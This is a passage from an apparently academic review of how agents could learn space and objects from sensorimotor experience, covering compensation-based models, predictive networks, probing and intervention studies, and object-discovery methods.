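The rat also helps with the problem of the robot that can adjust its camera's sensitivity. Two of the rat's 14 effective controls govern how much light enters its eyes, and counting by points of view alone would include them along with its movements. The final count of six leaves them out because the lamps in the simulation never brighten or dim, so they have no change to cancel. But if all the lamps could dim together, the rat could compensate by opening both pupils, and the count would rise to 7. *Discovering space* accepts that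 an agent in that position would treat brightness as an extra dimension of space.

The formula's main practical weakness is that it applies only to tiny changes. Larger movements produce sensory states that lie on a curved surface, and a technique that counts straight directions finds too many. For the two-eyed head, it worked well when no angle changed by more than a millionth of a degree, a precision no robot can achieve, and became less reliable as the movements grew. A technique designed for curved surfaces did no better at first, never finding the correct A or B and getting W right in only about 40 per cent of trials. Laflaquière and colleagues traced the failure to movements that affected the senses very unequally, so that the weaker effects looked like noise, and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to even out the effects.

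The number of dimensions is a small part of what people know about space. An agent that has correctly worked out that space has three dimensions can't yet tell which places are close together or whether it has returned to where it started.

### Matching body positions before and after a change

Terekhov and O'Regan get much more from compensation by recording which movement cancels which change. Their simplest agent is a tray with a light sensor inside. A "muscle" slides the sensor along a line, and another cell outputs the state of the muscle as a number p, which replaces m here. The agent has no other information about where its sensor is.

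Suppose an agent's light sensor reports its position x as p = x². The agent slides the sensor from one end of the tray to the other and lists the light reading for each value of p. If the whole scene then shifts by 2 in the direction of increasing x, the list no longer matches the light readings. However, the agent can find each earlier reading again by moving the sensor 2 units beyond where it first occurred, in the direction of the shift.

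The table shows this for two scenes. Each has one lamp two units above the line, and the light reading is again 1 divided by the squared distance to the lamp.

| p before | x before | x after | p after | Reading, lamp moves from 7 to 9 | Reading, lamp moves from 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.034 | 0.125 |

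The agent has access only to the values of p and the light readings, not to the two columns of positions. It pairs a value of p before the shift with a value after the shift whenever the readings agree. The matching function φ is the set of all these pairs. Here φ pairs 0 with 4, 1 with 9, and 4 with 16. The pairs are the same for both lamps, even though the lamps give quite different readings.

Symbols make it easier to see why this happens. The function π turns the sensor's position into p, and σ_e(x) is what the sensor registers at position x in surroundings e. The agent knows neither function.

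1. The value of p fixes the sensor's position, and the position fixes the sensation. The agent's sensorimotor map is therefore F_e(p) = σ_e(π⁻¹(p)), where π⁻¹ turns p back into a position.
2. The surroundings make a rigid displacement D and become e′. A sensor at D(x) now registers what it registered at x before, so σ_e′(D(x)) = σ_e(x).
3. The agent looks for pairs with F_e(p) = F_e′(p′). If every position gives a different sensation, the two sides agree only when the new position is D of the old one, or π⁻¹(p′) = D(π⁻¹(p)).
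4. Applying π to both sides gives p′ = π(D(π⁻¹(p))). In other words, φ = π ∘ D ∘ π⁻¹, where ∘ means "after".

In the example, π squares a number and D adds 2, so φ(p) = (√p + 2)². This formula doesn't include σ_e, which contains everything about the lamps. The agent needs a scene to find the pairs, but the scene doesn't affect which pairs exist. The same holds for Poincaré's spheres, where one walk corrected two turns that looked nothing alike. If the tray also moves, D is the displacement of the surroundings relative to the tray.

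The condition in step 3 matters. With the lamp above 4, the sensor gets 0.125 at positions 2 and 6. After the shift it gets 0.125 at positions 4 and 8, so the agent might wrongly pair 4 with 64. A second light sensor fixed beside the first would usually expose the error, because both readings would have to match. Terekhov and O'Regan (2019), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, also suggest letting the agent scan several scenes and keep only the functions that work in all of them.

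The functions depend on π, and so on the agent's body. An agent whose muscle reported x³ would pair 1 with 27 for the same shift. But the two agents' functions would combine in the same way. If the scene shifts by 2 and then by 3, the first agent's functions take 1 to 9 and then 9 to 36. The function for a single shift by 5 also takes 1 to 36. In general, the second function's π⁻¹ cancels the first function's π, leaving only the sum of the two displacements between the outer terms.

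This gives the agent a notion of relative position. Someone who has walked two routes from a doorway to a window knows that both end in the same place, even if the curtains have changed between walks. An agent can know this by combining the functions for the legs of each route and finding that the results agree, without comparing the views at the end. The derivation does not require x to be a place, and Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent living among sounds that would treat musical pitch as its space.

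Real displacements form a group, but the functions φ do not quite. Suppose the sensor can slide only from 0 to 10. When the scene shifts by 6, the agent can match only the positions from 0 to 4, because the rest of what it saw is now out of reach. When the scene shifts back, those positions return to where they were, so the combined function leaves p unchanged from 0 to 16 but has no pairs from 16 to 100. An agent whose scene had never moved would match every value from 0 to 100. The combined function is therefore only part of the function it should equal, and it isn't one that the agent would find by matching. An agent could decide to treat the part and the whole as the same displacement, which would be a small case of the tidying that Poincaré attributes to the mind.

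The functions also let the agent correct its distorted sense of its own body. The sensor moves equally far from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10, but p rises by 1 in the first move and by 19 in the second. The function for a shift by 1 covers both moves, pairing 0 with 1 and 81 with 100. Terekhov and O'Regan define the size of a function as the largest change it makes to any p, and the distance between two values of p as the size of the function that pairs them. Both moves therefore have a length of 19.

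They tested this in a simulation with two light sensors, five lamps and a muscle reading that severely distorted position. The agent underwent 191 sudden displacements and built a function for each. The functions had gaps near the points where the muscle reading hardly changed as the sensor moved. Even so, when a standard scaling technique placed the values of p along a line according to the new distances, their spacing closely matched that of the sensor's true positions.

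### A retina on a tray

Terekhov and O'Regan then simulated a two-dimensional agent consisting of a square tray in which a small retina slides in any direction without turning. Nine light sensors with different sensitivities sit at random places on the retina. Eight body-position sensors, scattered unevenly over the tray, respond more strongly the closer the retina comes. The agent therefore gets eight distorted readings of a position that two numbers could describe.

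The agent started beneath 200 randomly placed lights. It scanned them by moving the retina over the whole tray, jumped to a new place and scanned again. It then paired body readings from the two scans whenever all nine light sensors agreed to within 0.005. Repeating this for jumps to every point of a fine grid, up to nine-tenths of the tray's width away in each direction, produced 8,281 functions.

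Terekhov and O'Regan report that the agent got little help from learning only from rigid displacements. In pilot runs where the lights shifted and then stretched along one axis, the resulting functions had under 3 per cent as many pairs as a rigid displacement would give, and those pairs depended on the particular lights. An agent could filter out such functions by keeping only those with many pairs. Somebody would still have to set the minimum number of pairs, but the gap is so wide that almost any minimum would work. The runs tested only one kind of distortion.

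In one of the simulation's three tests, a ring of 40 lights moved, and then a ring, square, triangle or star moved from a different starting place. The agent compared its functions to judge whether the two displacements were the same. It matched displacements of the same size and direction even when the shapes differed and the light readings had changed in unrelated ways.

In another test, the agent jumped while the ring either kept its shape or stretched or shrank by up to half its width, and the agent had to detect whether the ring had changed. It searched its stored functions for the one that best fit the new readings. If even that one left a large error, the agent concluded that its surroundings had changed. Comparing the two scans directly would have misled it, because a ring that had changed shape could look more like the original scan than an unchanged ring seen from a new place. The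 agent's method worked however far it had jumped. Terekhov and O'Regan describe this as grasping space as an "unchanging medium" through which the agent moves.

The last test concerned relative position. The agent made a single jump, returned to its starting point, and then took two, three or four shorter jumps to a place at or near the same destination. The lights were new each time so that it couldn't recognise the view. By combining its functions, it could tell which routes ended where the single jump had. It was most accurate with two jumps and less accurate with three or four, because small errors accumulated.

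Terekhov and O'Regan set the thresholds for these judgements so that the agent would accept 90 per cent of displacements that were nearly identical and 90 per cent of rings that had hardly changed. That success rate is therefore not a finding, but the tests do show that the agent's judgements track real displacement and real changes of shape, whatever the lights look like.

The agent's movements also limit what it can treat as spatial. Its retina can't turn, so it would classify an object's orientation as a non-spatial property, like colour. An agent that could stretch its retina, in a world where things often stretched, would count stretching as a displacement. Terekhov and O'Regan also admit that their method relies on the sensor moving inside the body, where each muscle reading corresponds to one position. A walking animal has no such reading, because its legs return to the same posture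 at every stride even though the animal has moved.

### From neighbours to distances

An arm with a spare joint is harder to handle because many postures put its sensor in the same place. *Discovering space* addresses this by combining compensation with points of view. The simulated arm has four joints, a fixed base and three segments, each one unit long. Its tip carries a simple eye with six light-sensitive cells. The object it faces is made of ten points of light and can shift in the plane but can't turn.

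The simulation begins with the arm in one posture. The object moves to a new place, and the agent looks for a posture that restores the earlier sensation. If it finds one, it stores that posture's whole point of view, which is again a loop of postures. Occasionally the simulation rearranges the ten lights at random. No posture can cancel that change, so the agent discards the experience and waits for the next change.

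The object visited about 4,000 places on a grid that extended well beyond the arm's reach, and the arm compensated for 648 of the moves. As in the earlier simulation of points of view, the program used the arm's geometry as a shortcut to find the loops, and this time it found the compensating postures that way too. The arm could turn its eye, but the eye faced the same way in all 648 postures, because the object never turned and so turning the eye never cancelled a change. When Laflaquière and colleagues had mapped every point of view of a similar arm, the eye's direction appeared as an extra dimension. Compensation removed that dimension here, as it removed the rat's control of its pupils.

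At this stage the agent has 648 loops and no information about how they are arranged. It needs a distance between loops, but it can only measure distances between postures, in joint angles. *Discovering space* uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any posture in either loop to the nearest posture in the other. Two loops are therefore close only if every posture in each has a close neighbour in the other.

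A standard technique then produced a map that kept neighbouring loops together. The map was a two-dimensional sheet whose neighbouring points corresponded to neighbouring positions of the eye. The agent had therefore recovered the topology of the plane in which its eye moves, but not its distances. The sheet curled into a tube, and the technique could flatten it only by cutting it open. Moving the eye by the same amount gave a longer step on some parts of the map than on others, because the joints have to turn further in some postures.

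Poincaré considered a version of this problem. He asks how a man with a single immovable eye could know that two points on his retina are as far apart as two other points, and answers that the question would be meaningless for such a man. People can answer it because they can move their eyes, and two lengths are equal if a single small movement carries the first pair of images onto the second.

*Discovering space* gives the arm the same kind of evidence. The agent looks at the object from many points of view and remembers each sensation. The object then moves once, and the agent finds a compensating point of view for each of the old ones. All these changes of viewpoint cancel the same displacement, so they should all have the same length. If one displacement takes the agent from viewpoint A to A′ and from viewpoint B to B′, the map must satisfy

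distance(A, A′) = distance(B, B′).

The rule requires these distances to be equal but doesn't specify how large they are, so the program set every distance in a group that should be equal to the group's current average. Averaging alone would not guarantee that a displacement twice as long gets twice the distance, so the program then redrew the map in two or three dimensions, which forced the distances to be consistent with each other. It repeated both steps with the new distances, ten times in all.

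In two dimensions, the tube opened into a flat, regular grid that closely matched the true positions of the eye. The match was affine, meaning that the whole grid could be evenly stretched or slanted relative to those positions. The agent could learn little more from this evidence, because an object that never turns gives it no way to learn that a step forward is as long as a step sideways, since no shift carries one onto the other. In three dimensions, the map stayed slightly bent. The rule makes opposite sides of each small square equal but doesn't constrain the diagonals, so the map could fold without breaking the rule. It reproduced short distances well but made long ones too short.

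Laflaquière and colleagues tested whether the better map was useful by giving the agent a reaching task. It had to find the shortest route from one point of view to another through a series of nearby ones. With the original map, the agent chose routes that were as straight as possible on the map but moved the eye along a curve in the plane. With the corrected map, the eye moved in a nearly straight line. They report only three pairs of start and target, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. But the difference is expected, because an agent can always find some route if its map has the right neighbours, but it needs the right distances to choose the shortest one.

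Letting the object turn would supply some of the missing evidence, but it would also introduce errors. When an object turns about a point, an eye far from that point has to travel further to compensate than an eye close to it, so the rule would treat changes of viewpoint of different lengths as equal. *Discovering space* suggests that the agent might first separate turns from shifts by how they combine. Two shifts give the same result in either order, but a turn and a shift generally do not.

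The agent also needs the world to stay still while it searches for a compensating posture, and it needs the whole scene to move as one piece. In an ordinary room, a ball can roll while the table stays where it is. If the agent follows the ball, its view of the table changes, and no movement restores everything it sensed before. The agent can solve this by moving its base, as people do when they walk, because the whole room then shifts relative to it at once. It can also look for compensation in only part of its sensory state, as Poincaré's observer does when she follows an object with her eye and keeps its image on the same spot of her retina. A naive agent would first have to find out which of its sensor readings make up such a spot.

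## Spatial structure learned by predicting sensations

The program in *Discovering space* built the simulated arm's map in several steps, each designed with space in mind. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Alban Laflaquière and Michael Garcia Ortiz replaced these steps with a single task. They trained a neural network to predict what an agent will sense after its next movement, then checked whether spatial structure had appeared inside the network as a by-product.

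They expected this because spatial structure should make prediction easier. Suppose two motor states have always produced the same sensation as each other. If the network represents both in the same way, the agent can use what it senses at one in a new environment to predict what it will sense at the other.

### An encoder and a predictor

The network has two parts. An encoder turns a motor state m into a short list of numbers h, the "code" for that motor state. The network uses the same encoder twice, on the present motor state m and on the next one m′, so a given posture always gets the same code. A predictor then takes both codes and the present sensation s, and outputs a guess ŝ′ at the next sensation:

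h = enc(m), h′ = enc(m′), ŝ′ = pred(h, h′, s).

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual sensation over K recorded transitions:

Loss = (1/K) Σ |ŝ′ − s′|².

The loss does not refer to positions or distances. The predictor has no access to e, the state of the environment, but h and s together carry information about it. Similarly, a person in the dark who knows where her hand is and feels the edge of a table can tell roughly where the table is.

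Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compare the codes with the sensor's true positions x, which the network never receives. One measure concerns topology, or which positions are neighbours:

D_topo = average over all pairs of ( |hᵢ − hⱼ| / largest code distance ) × exp( −50 |xᵢ − xⱼ| / largest true distance ).

The measure is large when the network gives very different codes to sensor positions that are close together. The exponential gives pairs of distant positions almost no weight, so the measure would not detect two distant positions that share a code.

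The other measure concerns distances. It first stretches, slants and shifts the whole set of codes to fit the true positions as well as possible, because compensation can't fix these properties. It then compares distances between the fitted codes h* with the true ones:

D_metric = average over all pairs of | |h*ᵢ − h*ⱼ| − |xᵢ − xⱼ| | / largest true distance.

### Three ways for the world to move

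The agent explores by choosing two motor states at random and recording the sensation at each. The only thing Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz vary is when the surroundings move.

If the surroundings jump to a new place during each transition, between the two readings, the present sensation doesn't help predict the next one, so the theory predicts arbitrary codes. If the surroundings never move, motor states that put the sensor in the same place always give the same reading, and nearby places give similar readings, so the codes should show which positions are neighbours. If the surroundings move only between transitions, the agent can get the same two sensations from two different pairs of postures, as in Poincaré's compensation, and the codes should also reproduce relative distances.

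Movement of the world should affect the distances between the codes learned for different positions. In a world that never moves, the next sensation depends only on the next posture, so the predictor can ignore s and work as a lookup table. Any code that gives different positions different values is then sufficient. For three positions in a row, the codes 1, 4 and 9 work as well as 1, 2 and 3.

When the world moves between transitions, the same posture gives different sensations at different times, so the table fails. The predictor has to infer from s where the sensor is relative to its surroundings, and then allow for the size and direction of the next movement. A step to the right always adds 1 if the codes are 1, 2 and 3, but if they are 1, 4 and 9, it adds 3 in one place and 5 in another, and the predictor has to learn to correct for this.

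### Results in a grid and in a room

The simpler of the two simulated worlds is a 10-by-10 grid of cells that wraps around at the edges. Each cell gives the sensor four numbers, which vary smoothly across the grid. The sensor can reach 25 cells around the agent's base. The agent has three motor values: two set the sensor's position through a distorting formula, and the third has no effect.

In the other world, an arm with three segments carries a small colour camera around a room with 16 randomly placed objects. The camera moves in a horizontal plane and always faces the same way. The network receives each image as a list of 768 numbers, without being told which pixels are next to each other.

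Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz ran every combination 50 times, with 150,000 transitions per run.

| When the world moves | Predicted structure | Result in the grid | Result in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| During each transition | None | Arbitrary codes | A rough layout of positions |
| Never | Neighbours | Correct neighbours, distorted distances | Mostly correct neighbours, with some twists |
| Only between transitions | Neighbours and relative distances | Both correct | Both correct |

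The grid results match the predictions. Whenever the world stayed still during transitions, the network gave the same code to motor states that differed only in the useless third value. Its codes therefore formed a two-dimensional sheet, although the motor states have three dimensions. When the world also moved between transitions, the sheet became a regular grid that lined up with the true positions.

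D_topo is weaker evidence than it looks that the network put neighbouring cells next to each other. Its exponential gives a pair of motor states that reach adjacent cells about one seven-thousandth the weight of a pair that reach the same cell. In the grid world, D_topo therefore mainly measures whether the network has recognised equivalent motor states. The evidence about neighbouring cells comes from D_metric and from plots of the codes.

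The results in the room differed from the predictions in two ways. First, some structure appeared even when the room moved during every transition. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls. When the arm is stretched to the right, the agent never sees the far left of the room, so each posture has its own typical range of views, and these ranges change gradually with position. Second, when the room never moved, the codes were sometimes twisted because two distant places looked alike. Moving the room between transitions removed this problem, since two places that look alike with the room in one position usually look different with it in another.

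The spatial structure appeared even though the network's predictions in the room were far from perfect. It also appeared with codes of 25 numbers instead of three, and with bodies that had six motor values.

However, the original argument was that spatial codes help an agent predict transitions it has not yet experienced. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did not measure how well the network predicts such transitions, because they only wanted to know whether the structure would appear. It may have appeared simply because regular codes are easier for this kind of network to learn, in which case it is partly due to the network's architecture. As with the arm in *Discovering space*, the world also has to stay still while the agent takes its readings.

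### Newer predictive networks

Later researchers have trained larger networks on similar tasks and examined them with probes. A probe is a simple formula, fitted after the network is trained, that estimates something, such as the agent's position, from the network's internal state. If the estimates are accurate on new examples, the information is called "decodable".

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) trained a network on 100,000 random steps through an empty grid room. The agent sees the cells in front of it, and the network compresses each view into a code of 32 numbers. The network then predicts the next code from the current code and the agent's action.

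A probe could then identify which of four directions the agent was facing with an accuracy of 0.647, compared with 0.547 for an untrained encoder with random connections. Guessing gives 0.25, so the untrained encoder already provided about three quarters of the trained one's advantage over guessing.

For position, Fang tested whether the codes for two situations were more alike when the agent's locations were closer. The rank correlation was 0.144, against 0.029 for untrained encoders. This is the fivefold improvement Fang describes, but a correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ranks. The correlations are averages over three training runs with different random starting values.

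Fang claims more broadly that good prediction and spatial structure both come from the geometry of the world. Over 20 checkpoints of a single run, prediction error fell as accuracy for direction rose, with a correlation of −0.61. But any two quantities that change steadily during training can correlate. Once Fang removed the overall trend, the correlation shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.28).

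Fang therefore relies more on an experiment that strengthens a term in the loss until the encoder gives every view the same code. Prediction and spatial structure then fail together. But as Fang concedes, this destroys all the information in the code, not only the spatial part. So the joint failure doesn't show that one depends on the other.

Another problem is that Fang's network predicts its own next code, not the next view, so it can lower its prediction error by making its codes more alike. The average distance between codes fell by 93 per cent during training, even in the version meant to prevent this.

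Fang also reports a failure in a world of four rooms joined by narrow doorways. An agent moving at random explored little of it, spending over 97 per cent of its steps in the room where it started, and the accuracy for direction never exceeded 30 per cent.

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, studied the effect of exploration. Their agents move through a branching maze with 127 junctions and dead ends and learn to predict where each move will take them. All the agents have the same network and loss, but some mostly seek new information while others mostly head for a reward.

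Over 30 runs, the explorers developed better-organised internal states. As they moved deeper into the maze, their internal states changed in a consistent direction, and paths through the maze produced smoother paths through the states. The agents that found the reward fastest were mostly explorers that occasionally went after it. Shilova and colleagues also trained the network on the recorded paths of real mice, and the paths of the more exploratory mice produced better-organised states. However, the network is given the identity of every location, so it learns how locations are connected without having to discover that they exist.

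Other networks develop activity like that of the cells animals use to navigate. A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular spot, and a grid cell fires at many spots arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Wang and Morris (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network to predict its next sensation from its own motion and from earlier sensations, some of which they hid. Both kinds of activity appeared across 1,000 training configurations, although the training did not specify either. The amount of noise and hidden input affected the balance between them.

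*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports grid-like activity in a network that learned to predict its own movement without any spatial labels. The full model, which included this activity, also located itself more accurately and predicted views better. Both networks receive or predict the agent's motion through space, so they start with more than a naive agent has.

### Information a network contains and information it uses

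Being able to decode position from a network's internal states does not show that the network uses it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a probe recovered the paddle's position from the networks' internal states almost perfectly, but it did nearly as well on the raw pixels of the screen, which neither network had processed.

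The ball's position is a better test, because the same kind of probe failed on raw pixels and on an untrained network. In one of the trained networks, the probe accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position. But even this shows only that a researcher can extract the information from the network.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear difference between what a probe can read from a network's internal state and what affects the network's answer. They studied a twelve-layer network that counts shapes in an image, and copied parts of its internal state from one image to another to see whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the parts of the state that corresponded to the shapes, with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those parts into the state for another image had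 no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the corresponding parts could change the answer from one to two.

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that a probe could tell above from below with 94 per cent accuracy using the internal states of a model that answers questions about images. The model itself answered questions about above and below correctly only 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

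Changing a network's internal state and observing the effect gives stronger evidence, if the change is specific enough. Zhang pushed the state of one game network in the direction that the probe associated with the ball's position, and the network's predictions changed more the harder he pushed. But he measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. He also reports no comparison with pushes in random directions, and pushing harder in almost any direction might have had the same effect.

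In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) train an agent to find a hidden goal in a maze from first-person images. When they scrambled the outputs of the 32 units whose activity carried the most information about location, the average journey grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794. Scrambling the 32 least informative units made no difference. The agent's navigation clearly depends on the spatial units, though the least informative units may do little of anything.

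*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) goes further by inserting information as well as removing it. Its agent learns from sparse rewards, not from prediction. The agent sees only the nine cells around it in a 10 by 10 maze, and it keeps its memory each time it reaches the goal and returns to the start, so it can improve its route. It reached the goal 96 per cent of the time in 10,000 mazes it had not seen before.

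Li and Liu looked for the combinations of the network's 128 memory values that best matched the shapes of the agent's paths. They then ran several tests of how long the agent took to settle on a good route:

- Normally, it most often took about 250 steps.
- When they gave it the memory state that went with the best route, it took about 50.
- When they kept only the matching part of that state and randomised the rest, it still took about 50.
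- When they randomised the matching part and kept the rest, it went back to about 250.

These results are good evidence that the agent uses this part of its memory to navigate. They don't show whether the memory holds a map, because an agent that received a list of turns would also settle quickly on the best route. Blocking that route would help to tell the two apart, because only a map would still be useful.

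An earlier experiment comes closer to separating the two. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) sense only their own motion, yet they reach their goals in new environments about 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters transplanted one agent's memory into another after a journey, the second agent navigated far better than without it, including on the return journey. A memory that held only a list of turns for the outward trip would help less on the way back.

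The intervention that has changed behaviour most precisely so far was on a network with no sensors. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a network that had learned to predict the next move in random taxi rides through Manhattan, given the start, the destination and the moves so far. They found a pattern of activity for each street intersection. To test whether the network used these patterns, they removed the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new location. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so 8 per cent of the time with the patterns of random intersections.

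Beckmann and colleagues could also predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the patterns in the same network, accounting for about 99 per cent of the variation. In an untrained copy of the network, the figure was still about 50 per cent. They note that they have not shown that the trained network uses these coordinates. They did show that it uses the direction of the destination, because when they changed its internal signal for that direction, the taxi followed the new heading.

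These interventions all involve systems whose actions or inputs were spatial from the start, such as "left", "north" or the distance just travelled, whereas the 2019 network began with unlabelled motor values. Its predictor must use some of the information in the network's codes, because it has no other source of information about the agent's posture. But it need not use every feature of how the codes are arranged. In some runs in the room, the codes formed a sheet that bent into a third dimension, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz explain that the predictor could ignore the bend.

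They did not intervene on the codes, although the test would be simple. An experimenter could take the code for one posture, add the change in code that usually accompanies a step to the right, and check whether the network predicts the image the camera would receive one step to the right.

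## Objects as stable patterns of action and sensation

The codes that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network learned describe a sensor's position but not the objects in front of it. To learn about objects, a naive agent has to work out which of its sensations belong together. Laflaquière and Hemion propose that it can do this by looking for a part of its experience that stays predictable when the rest changes. They assume that an object is a rigid piece of matter that can move within its surroundings or appear in new ones. Wherever the object is, the same sensor movements lead from one part of it to another.

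### A network of predictable movements

Their definition of an object is

O_k = { {sᵢ}, {Δmᵢⱼ} }, such that P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α for every i and j.

O_k, the agent's record of object k, consists of a set of sensory states and the movements that lead from each state to each of the others. P is the probability that making the movement Δmᵢⱼ while sensing sᵢ results in sⱼ. The threshold α is deliberately vague because an agent with noisy sensors can never be as certain as one with perfect sensors.

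Suppose the values 3, 8, 5, 2 and 9 lie side by side on an object, and the agent's sensor covers three of them at a time. When the sensor reads (3, 8, 5), moving it two cells to the right gives (5, 2, 9), wherever the object is. If a movement takes the sensor past the object's edge, the new reading depends on what lies beyond the edge, so it changes when the object moves.

The definition requires a given change in motor values to move the sensor the same distance everywhere, which Laflaquière and Hemion assume. An agent for which this isn't true would first have to learn about displacements, for instance by building the matching functions that Terekhov and O'Regan describe.

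To find objects, the agent begins by exploring one scene completely. It stores each experience as a triple: the sensory state it started from, the movement it made and the sensory state that followed. At this point every stored movement has worked every time, so by the definition the whole scene is one object. Then something in the scene moves. Whenever the agent comes across a sensory state it has stored, it repeats the movements it remembers from there and checks whether they lead to the same results. After many changes of scene, it has an estimate for each transition:

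P = (number of scenes in which the transition held) / (number of scenes explored).

Transitions within an object keep a high probability, while those between the object and its surroundings soon fail. A clustering program then groups states that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest. Laflaquière and Hemion set the number of groups themselves, but they used the clustering mainly to display what the agent had learned.

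The method works only if the world changes slowly enough for the agent to explore each scene. Laflaquière and Hemion compare the agent to a baby playing with toys in bed, where little else moves. They think nobody could discover objects in a world where everything always changed quickly.

In the simpler experiment, the world was a line of 150 cells with random values from 1 to 10. An object of 40 cells, whose values never changed, covered part of the line, and the sensor read three neighbouring cells. A hand-set filter discarded readings with little contrast, which left 27 sensory states from the opening scene. The scene then changed 350 times as the object moved. By the end, seven of the states formed a group in which every transition had always held, and this group corresponded to the object.

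The background also formed a group because it had stayed the same throughout. Its transitions were nearly as reliable as the object's, failing only when the object covered part of it. When Laflaquière and Hemion gave the background a 5 per cent chance of changing at each new scene, the object's group was unaffected and the background's links became weak. At that rate a background lasts about 20 scenes on average, so few of its transitions can hold across 350 scenes. But an agent that spent its whole life in one room would still count the room as an object, because the formula doesn't distinguish an object from its surroundings.

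The other experiment used a grid of 50 by 50 cells, a three-by-three sensor, and three square objects, each 20 cells wide. Laflaquière and Hemion kept the objects apart in the opening scene because the agent stored new sensory states only during that scene. Later, the objects often overlapped and hid parts of each other. After another 350 changes, the agent had three groups with strong links, one for each object, and a group with weak links for the background.

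In *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018) let the agent learn throughout its exploration of 30 million random steps. The agent explores a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, each with one of three values. At each step, the background has a 5 per cent chance of changing completely, and each of two objects, five to seven pixels across, has a 10 per cent chance of moving. They call patterns that keep a fixed structure "proto-objects", because being an object may require other properties too.

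No still picture of this world could reveal an object, because the objects' pixels are as random as all the others. The agent still found both objects, and this time the program determined the number of groups itself. When the sensor was over an object, the agent could predict the rest of the object from the nine pixels the sensor was reading, but over the background it could not predict anything with confidence.

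Le Hir and colleagues then varied the simulation:

| Variation | Strongly linked groups |
|---|---|
| No record of motor commands | None |
| A background that never changes | Three, including the background |
| Five or more objects | No clear groups |
| Objects smaller than the sensor | None |
| An agent that can also rotate the objects | Two |
| Two objects that always move together | One |
| Two identical objects | One |

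Without motor commands, the agent can learn only which sensor readings tend to follow others. A sensor that jumps at random can move from any part of an object to almost anywhere. On a small grid, five objects cover each other so often that few transitions stay reliable, though a larger grid would have room for more objects. An object smaller than the sensor never fills it, so every reading includes some of the changing background.

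In the version with rotation, turning an object changes every picture the agent can get from it, but the change is predictable, so the object's states stay linked. The agent's record can therefore include what happens when it acts on the object, as well as what it would sense by moving its sensor.

### Objects as exceptions to a map

Modayil and Kuipers (2008), in *The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot*, used a physical robot that measured the distance to its surroundings with a laser about 40 centimetres above the floor, taking one reading per degree. The robot already had a program that maps a room while tracking the robot's position, so it was not a naive agent. Modayil and Kuipers treat this ability as one a robot could have learned at an earlier stage.

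The mapping program assumes nothing in the room moves. When something enters a place the map records as empty, the laser readings conflict with the map. The robot groups conflicting readings that lie within half a metre of each other, tracks each group over time, and combines views from several sides into a shape. Modayil and Kuipers describe an object as "an explanation for some subset of an agent's experience", in this case the readings that the map can't explain.

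Modayil and Kuipers's method is almost the reverse of Laflaquière and Hemion's. Laflaquière and Hemion's agent finds an object because it is more predictable than its surroundings, so an unchanging background makes the object harder to find. Modayil and Kuipers's robot needs an unchanging background because it detects objects as departures from that background. One weakness is that the robot will treat a wardrobe as part of the wall if nobody ever moves it.

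The robot modelled ten objects, including chairs, bins and a yoga ball, five times each, and the shapes it recorded for the same object were nearly identical. It also moved at random near a recycling bin for about ten minutes and learned which of its movements changed what, for example that driving forward moves the bin when the bin is within 22 centimetres and roughly straight ahead. It then used what it had learned to push the bin to a target two metres away. It succeeded in all ten attempts, ending nine centimetres from the target on average. It never learned to turn the bin, which slid off the bumper whenever the robot pushed it off-centre.

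The robot's knowledge of the bin is richer than anything in the grid simulations because it includes how to move the bin to a particular place. However, Modayil and Kuipers chose the quantities the robot tracked, such as the distance and angle to an object.

### Monty and its reference frames

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty, a system that recognises objects by moving a sensor over them. Monty starts with still more spatial knowledge. It is based on the theory that the neocortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects through movement.

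In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty in simulation. Its sensor covers only a small patch of an object's surface. For each patch, Monty detects features such as colour, curvature and the direction the surface faces. It stores them at a point in a "reference frame", a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object. Monty's model of a mug is a cloud of such points.

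To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large set of guesses, each specifying an object, its orientation and the sensor's position on it. When the sensor moves, each guess implies a new position on its object. The guess gains support if the features stored at that position match the new reading, and loses support if the sensed surface faces a different way from the one the guess predicts. If the two best guesses are a fork and a spoon, Monty can move the sensor to the place where they differ most.

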